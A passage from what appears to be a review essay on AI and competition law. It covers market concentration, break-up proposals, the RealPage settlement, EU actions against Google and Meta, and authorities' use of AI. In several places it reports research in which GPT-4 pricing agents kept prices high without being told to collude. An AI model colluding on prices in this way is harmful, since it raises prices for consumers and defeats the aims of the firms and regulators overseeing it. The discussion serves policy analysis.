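McLean answers that competition usually encourages innovation. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought monopolists were best placed to pay for research, while Kenneth Arrow thought they had little reason to do it. Later work seemed to show that innovation peaked at moderate levels of competition, but McLean cites newer studies in which it rises with competition and then levels off. The best example is the US government's 1984 breakup of the telephone monopoly AT&T. Patenting in telecommunications rose by 19 per cent afterwards, mainly because of companies unconnected to AT&T's old system.

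McLean also points out that public money paid for much of the research behind the iPhone, and that new inventions are not always good for people. Both points are fair, but they leave open who would pay to train the next foundation model. Calling an argument rhetoric also does not refute it. An authority can check Barnett's claim that developers have several partners, for example, by reading the contracts.

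### What the market looks like in 2026

The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (July 2026) separates firms that use AI from firms that develop it. Adopting non-generative AI was not associated with a significant increase in market power. For generative AI, the study found signs of opportunity for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that were already more capable.

The results for developers are more worrying. Concentration in AI innovation is correlated with concentration in sales, and AI patenting is correlated with faster growth in markups (the difference between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit), particularly in information and communication technology. These correlations fit Spulber's explanation as well as Hutchinson's, since a firm that invents something useful can raise its markup without excluding competitors. The finding on adoption weakens any general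 claim that using AI gives firms market power. It is weaker evidence against Hutchinson, because an average over many ordinary firms could hide what happens at a few very large ones.

The OECD also found that AI start-ups attract plenty of venture capital but that large incumbents often buy them. This supports Takigawa's emphasis on mergers more directly than it supports the idea that data alone keeps newcomers out.

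Competition among foundation models is intense. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that developers stay at the frontier, measured by quality and price, for only a few months. However, the same few firms can keep overtaking one another. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hold 84% of AI* reports that in July 2026 the French competition authority put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 per cent of the market for AI agents, which carry out tasks for users.

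The strongest public models in late 2026 come from the same three companies. The Mercatus Center points out that independent developers raise hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars from institutional investors and venture capitalists, so developers do not depend entirely on the technology giants for money. But they still have to obtain chips and computing power.

Google most closely resembles the company that Stucke and Ezrachi fear. It develops its own chips, runs a large cloud business, and can put its models into its search engine and Android. So far, these advantages have not put it far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic.

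Chinese developers put pressure on all three. They make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are only months behind the leaders. A company that runs such a model on its own computers does not have to send its users' questions to the developer, which breaks the feedback loop that Stucke and Ezrachi describe. Customers who do not need the newest model can also switch to an open-weight one if prices rise, though they still need chips to run it.

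The critics of intervention therefore have a stronger case about models than about their inputs. In other work from 2026, the OECD notes that prices have fallen and leadership has changed hands repeatedly, but it finds computing power, data and skills strongly concentrated and expects the risks to grow. Stucke and Ezrachi explain convincingly how a supplier of chips or cloud services could hold back a rival developer, but they do not document a case in which such a supplier has driven a developer out of the market.

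### Where to cut

If a few firms keep their power, one possible remedy is to break them up. Takigawa advises against this because it could weaken the incentive to innovate. Schinkel and van Oosten (2025), in *Breaking up Big Tech*, think it can work if the firms are split in the right place. They doubt that behavioural remedies are enough, because an authority has to police them constantly and firms find ways around them. The DMA allows forced sales only as a last resort.

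They want to solve the problem of "information bias", which occurs when a platform deliberately steers users away from what suits them best and towards what benefits the platform. They imagine a driver who asks Google Maps for a restaurant. The best one is close to the route, but Google earns money from another that requires a detour, so it recommends that one. The driver will probably never find out. If a rival service were as good, Google would risk losing users, but its maps are better partly because so many drivers supply it with information.

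Splitting Google Maps into two competing map services would therefore make both worse. Schinkel and van Oosten propose keeping the map whole but separating it from the businesses that profit from its recommendations. More generally, they would separate a platform's recommender system, which produces search results and rankings, from its other services, such as its own shops, delivery and advertising. They suggest doing this to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Apple. Users would also have the right to take their data elsewhere, so that rival recommenders could eventually compete.

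Other economists would rather undo past mergers. John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti argue that the most natural place to split a company is often where it merged with another. Such breakups are easier to plan, but Schinkel and van Oosten want a principle that goes beyond recent acquisitions, since a platform can develop a conflict of interest without buying another company.

Scholars have raised several objections to break-ups. Andrei Hagiu and colleagues found that barring a platform from selling on its own marketplace can make shopping less convenient and weaken price competition. Jean Tirole, a Nobel laureate in economics, warns that in fast-moving markets it is hard to identify a stable part to separate, and that firms can deliberately entangle their services to make separation harder. A recommendation service that was split off would also need income, and if it earned commissions from the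 businesses it recommended, it would again have an incentive to bias its recommendations.

These cuts would do little about chips or cloud computing, because they separate advice from commerce, not the layers of the AI supply chain from each other. Forcing cloud companies to give up their stakes in model developers would address this more directly, though if Barnett is right, it could also cut off money that developers need. AI agents make Schinkel and van Oosten's line even harder to draw, because an agent may choose a restaurant and book the table in one step, while a search engine only recommends the restaurant.

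## What have competition authorities taken from this scholarship?

Competition authorities have taken little from this scholarship that anyone can trace to a particular article. Scholars and authorities often reach similar conclusions about algorithms and AI, but they read the same experiments and follow the same court cases, so agreement alone does not show that one persuaded the other. A citation in an official paper is better evidence, though the article may have been cited only for completeness. When the head of an authority writes for the journal, the ideas may have come from the authority, so the article does not prove that the journal influenced it.

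### What official papers cite

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts regular meetings of competition authorities, for which its staff write background papers. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023) cites only one article from the Journal of Antitrust Enforcement, the one by Beneke and Mackenrodt. An endnote cites *Artificial Collusion*, the critique of the Q-learning experiments, for the point that academics had repeatedly called for a change of policy. The endnote then lists seven works that did so, including Beneke and Mackenrodt's, without describing their proposals. OECD staff evidently knew of the article, but the endnote does not show that they took up its remedies.

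Two later papers do not cite the journal. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) cites only 29 official documents and a law firm's blog post. Scholars' ideas can still reach such a paper through the official studies it cites, but they may be old by then. The paper calls collusion between self-taught programs a hypothetical risk, partly because, according to a 2019 French and German study, the programs take a long time to learn and firms might lose money in the meantime. By 2024, Fish and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 could keep prices high without such training.

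The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) draws on far more academic work. Its 160 references include Stucke and Ezrachi's article on the AI supply chain, but nothing from the *Journal of Antitrust Enforcement*, which Ezrachi co-edits. It relies heavily on an article by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright in the *International Journal of Industrial Organization* when discussing who should be responsible for what software does. Because it can be hard to tell why an AI system acted as it did, the OECD repeats the suggestion that authorities may need rights to audit such systems, or to see documents about their data and design, more than they need new prohibitions. It also suggests asking whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented its software's conduct. These papers do use scholarship, but mostly from other journals.

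Ezrachi's influence is easier to see than the journal's. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) attributed much of the debate about data and collusion to *Virtual Competition*, the 2016 book by Ezrachi and Stucke. In 2017 Ezrachi attended the OECD's first meeting on algorithms and collusion, where a paper he wrote with Stucke was one of three academic submissions. Officials have therefore been able to learn his views without reading the journal.

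### The French inquiry

Heads of competition authorities write for the journal, but seldom about AI. Martijn Snoep wrote there about climate agreements, although he said at an event on blockchain that algorithmic collusion was the Dutch authority's biggest concern. The clearest exception is *The competitive dynamics of generative artificial intelligence* (Coeuré, 2025), which opened the journal's first issue of 2025. In it, Coeuré, who heads the French Autorité de la concurrence, presents the authority's sector inquiry into generative AI (a study of a whole market that accuses no particular firm).

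The Autorité had already published its findings on 28 June 2024, as opinion 24-A-05. It found that barriers to entry were high because developers of foundation models need specialised chips, cloud computing, data, skilled staff and a lot of money, and the largest technology firms have an advantage in most of these. It was concerned that the industry depended on CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips, and that Nvidia was investing in cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which buy those chips. It also looked at the free credits that cloud providers give to start-ups, which help them get started but can tie them to a provider that is expensive to leave later.

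Most of the opinion's recommendations relied on existing powers. It recommended that the European Commission consider designating under the DMA cloud services that offer access to AI models. It also recommended that large platforms disclose more about their minority stakes in AI companies, which merger control can miss, and that governments invest more in public supercomputers, which private developers could use for a fee. Coeuré likewise argues for public investment and for industrial policy that promotes competition, so that more people share the benefits of AI.

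The ideas in this article came from the authority. The article brought the Autorité's opinion to a wider academic audience more than eight months after the Autorité adopted it, so it cannot have shaped the opinion. The OECD's November 2025 paper cited the opinion, not the article, for the French findings.

The Autorité continued with a December 2025 study of AI's energy use and a July 2026 opinion on AI agents. According to Linklaters lawyers Malloch, Green and Rudra, the opinion recommends using competition law, the DMA and the EU's AI Act before writing new laws, because new rules would take too long for such a fast-moving field.

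### Guidance on pricing software

Authorities have dealt most confidently with cases where people agreed on prices and software carried out the agreement. Two British cases required no new theory. In 2016 the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Trod and GB Eye, two sellers of posters on Amazon, had agreed not to undercut each other and had set their pricing software accordingly. The British energy regulator found two suppliers using software to avoid approaching each other's customers.

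Software that several competitors buy from the same supplier is harder to judge. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission warned that subscribing to a shared pricing tool may lead to an unlawful exchange of information if the tool uses the subscribers' commercially sensitive data. According to the OECD, the CMA issued similar guidance that year. Firms may feed public data into pricing software, but using a tool that pools competitors' sensitive information could amount to collusion. The CMA had already said in 2018 that using the same algorithm is not unlawful by itself.

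This guidance covers Harrington's shared-supplier problem, but it gives an authority no basis to act when firms use separate programs that read only public prices, however high those prices are.

The Japanese authority may treat a supplier of pricing algorithms as an unlawful monopolist, without holding its clients liable, if the supplier provides the great majority of such algorithms in the market and coordinates its clients' prices without their knowledge. This avoids the main difficulty with Beneke and Mackenrodt's proposal on suppliers because it doesn't require anyone else to have broken the law, but it applies only to very large suppliers.

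Germany and Italy have come closer to addressing tacit collusion itself. Since 2023, section 32f of the German competition act has let the national authority order remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, without proving that anyone broke the law. Uniform conduct by firms is listed as one possible source of disruption, and forced sales are allowed as a last resort. An Italian decree of 2023, which began as a response to high air fares to Sicily and Sardinia, also lets the authority impose structural or behavioural remedies after an inquiry. These powers could support the divestitures that Beneke and Mackenrodt suggested without a change to the definition of an agreement. But both laws deal with markets in general, and neither depends on their argument about software.

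The Italian authority then examined the air fares. It collected prices automatically from airlines' websites and used programs that simulated different kinds of customer to see whether the airlines charged them different amounts. In its preliminary report in 2024, it found that airlines still relied mostly on fixed rules and human control, and that personalised fares were rare. These tests resemble those Beneke and Mackenrodt wanted, but the authority observed the software only from outside.

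In an earlier case against Amazon, the Italian authority had tried controlled inputs on the algorithm that chooses which seller's offer to feature. The OECD notes that such tests may miss how an algorithm works overall, or how it will behave after learning more. The DMA lets the Commission inspect gatekeepers' algorithms, and the bill behind Britain's digital markets law included a power to make firms run specified tests. Both regimes are for very large digital firms, so neither helps much with petrol stations.

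How urgent this is depends partly on how many firms use pricing algorithms, and older surveys suggest that few did. The OECD reports that 6 per cent of 2,125 Dutch firms used them in 2019, as did 17 per cent of 106 Danish online sellers. Those surveys predate language models that can set prices from a plain written instruction, so they are a poor guide to 2026.

### RealPage

The most important American case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data about their leases and that it used the data to advise all of them. The department added several landlords as defendants in January 2025, and in November it filed a settlement with RealPage.

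National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms. RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. The Justice Department also wanted to stop landlords from exchanging data in other ways, such as at revenue-management meetings attended by competitors. A court-appointed monitor will check on the company. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press.

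The court gave RealPage's settlement final approval in May 2026, according to the headline of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). Landlords have been settling separately. A judge approved Greystar's settlement in March 2026, and Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026) reported another on 1 July. Five days later the Justice Department (2026) proposed a settlement with Willow Bridge, alleging that landlords who used the software understood that it would probably align their prices.

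Some of these terms resemble what scholars had proposed. RealPage, the software's supplier, was the first defendant and has to change particular features of its software, both of which fit Beneke and Mackenrodt's ideas. The limits on data are narrower than Sethi's because they cover only non-public data, so RealPage may still use rents that landlords advertise openly. The terms include no fine or forced sale. The department also did not need a theory of software that learns to collude, because it alleged that competitors had shared secrets through a middleman.

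California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, addresses a similar concern. It covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or supplying one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing somebody to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a case, because a plaintiff no longer has to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help with a difficulty that has defeated several American claims, but a plaintiff who does not allege coercion still has to prove an agreement.

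### Criminal charges

In the United States, people can go to prison for fixing prices. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal enforcement in the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a speech called *Old Crime, New Code* in San Francisco on 14 May 2026. He said that this also applies to arrangements made through software.

The speech compares a shared pricing tool to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with each competitor are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors themselves is the rim. Competitors who have such an agreement have formed a cartel, but if there is none, a court will probably treat the contracts as ordinary software contracts and weigh their benefits against their harms. *Gibson v. Cendyn* and another claim about hotel prices failed mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competitors, while a court in Seattle let a claim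 against the software company Yardi go ahead.

Glad then considered a language model as the hub. If two competitors feed confidential data into the same model, and each knows that its data will shape the prices recommended to the other, the department could regard that understanding as the agreement, even if the two never spoke. A manager who knowingly relies on such a system could not deny intent by pointing out that the model chose the price. This reasoning reaches further than the hotel cases, but it still depends on what people knew. It would not cover the main experiment by Fish and colleagues, in which the agents shared no confidential data.

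Glad is also more optimistic than Beneke and Mackenrodt about detection, because software leaves logs and timestamps, and engineers, data scientists and salespeople may all know what it does. Any of them could report collusion, and in January 2026 the department paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about online car auctions. This argument is good where people have agreed on something, but if two programs have learned to collude by themselves, employees may not know of any wrongdoing to report.

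Glad said the speech did not preview a legal theory for bringing charges. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that no court has yet tested criminal liability for pricing algorithms. A 2015 prosecution ended in a guilty plea, and in the rent case the department considered criminal charges before choosing a civil case.

### AI markets

Authorities have described the same dangers in foundation models as Stucke and Ezrachi. The European Commission, CMA, Justice Department and FTC named three in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (July 2024). A few companies might control chips, computing power, data and expertise. Large digital firms might extend their existing power into AI, for instance through their control of distribution. They might also use partnerships and investments to neutralise potential challengers. The authorities promised to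 act before such harms became irreversible, which is the early action Barnett objects to. However, they announced no cases or remedies and accepted that some partnerships may do no harm.

Several of the partnerships have since gone through detailed merger review in the UK and the EU, and Malloch and colleagues report that all of these reviews ended in unconditional clearance. This fits Barnett's side of the argument, although an authority that clears a partnership as a merger can still act later if the larger partner abuses its power.

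The Commission has been tougher on firms that control access to users or content. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while an investigation continues. The Commission had imposed such interim measures only once before since 2004. The case is a clear example of foreclosure, because a rival assistant that cannot reach people on WhatsApp loses a large group of possible customers. It also supports Stucke and Ezrachi's view that power over an older platform can carry over into AI.

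In December 2025, the Commission opened another investigation into Google's use of other people's work. It is examining whether Google gives itself better access to publishers' and YouTube content than rival AI developers can get. It is also examining whether Google treats publishers unfairly by using their articles in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, without paying them or letting them refuse. The investigation was still open in late July 2026. By then, the CMA had imposed rules on Google about the use of content in AI Overviews, under a newer British law that lets it set requirements for an individual firm.

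The Commission opened the Google case under Article 102, although the DMA was also available. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible, said that parts of the case could have worked under the DMA but that abuse of dominance offered a more complete approach. This complicates Cass-Gottlieb's argument in the journal for advance rules. Lawmakers wrote the DMA's list of duties before AI assistants became common, so the list can miss new conduct.

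The Commission nevertheless concluded in its first review of the DMA, in April 2026, that the act was fit for purpose and needed no amendment. It made AI and cloud computing priorities for enforcement, and left open whether to designate AI services as "virtual assistants", a category meant for products like Siri, or to create a new category for them. In July it adopted two binding decisions on Google:

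- Rival AI assistants must get access to Android features that is as effective as the access Google's own Gemini has. Google has until July 2027 to comply.
- Google must share anonymised search data with competing search engines and AI chatbots on fair terms, starting by January 2027.

The second decision directly addresses Takigawa's feedback loops, since rivals could improve their services with data that only Google's users generate. Whether it works will depend on how useful the data remains after anonymisation. In the same month the Commission fined Google €890 million, partly for favouring its own services in search results. Schinkel and van Oosten would address that kind of bias by splitting the company, which the Commission did not do.

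### Authorities' own use of AI

Beneke and Mackenrodt hoped that machine learning would help authorities set fines, but so far authorities seem to use AI mostly for less ambitious work. In *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities*, published in *Stanford Computational Antitrust*, May (2026), a competition expert at the OECD, divides that work into gathering intelligence and doing everyday tasks more efficiently.

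Authorities use software to gather intelligence because it can read far more than officials can. One project analysed 300,000 transcripts of calls between companies and their investors from 2004 to 2022 for signs that firms were using public remarks to coordinate, and reportedly led to inspections by the Commission. Brazil's authority used data screening to help uncover a cartel in highway construction. Canada's authority has a generative AI platform to help it get through large volumes of documents, and the French authority has made its past decisions easier to search. The Mexican and Dutch authorities have tried using AI to design remedies, in some cases by simulating how a remedy would work. This may be the most useful application for pricing algorithms, because Inderst and Thomas's test depends on predicting how a remedy would work.

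May suggests judging intelligence tools by how many promising leads they produce and how many of those leads become successful cases. This is sensible because a tool that flags hundreds of innocent firms would use up the staff time it was supposed to save.

The most obvious risk is that a language model invents a fact or a precedent and the authority relies on it in a case. May points out that better models may not remove this danger, because people check less carefully when mistakes are rare. Authorities also hold companies' confidential documents, which could leak through an outside service. Staff may use a chatbot without permission, and it may belong to a company the authority is investigating. An authority also has to explain its decisions, which is difficult if it cannot say how its software reached a result.

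Authorities also face practical obstacles to using AI. Old records may be incomplete or hard to search, staff may resist new ways of working, and public salaries rarely attract AI specialists. Building its own tools gives an authority more control and teaches it about the technology, while buying them is faster but makes it depend on a supplier. Small authorities have the most to gain from labour-saving software but are the least able to hire people to run it, so May warns that AI could widen the gap between them and large authorities. May recommends that each authority set clear rules on AI use from the top and share its experience with others.
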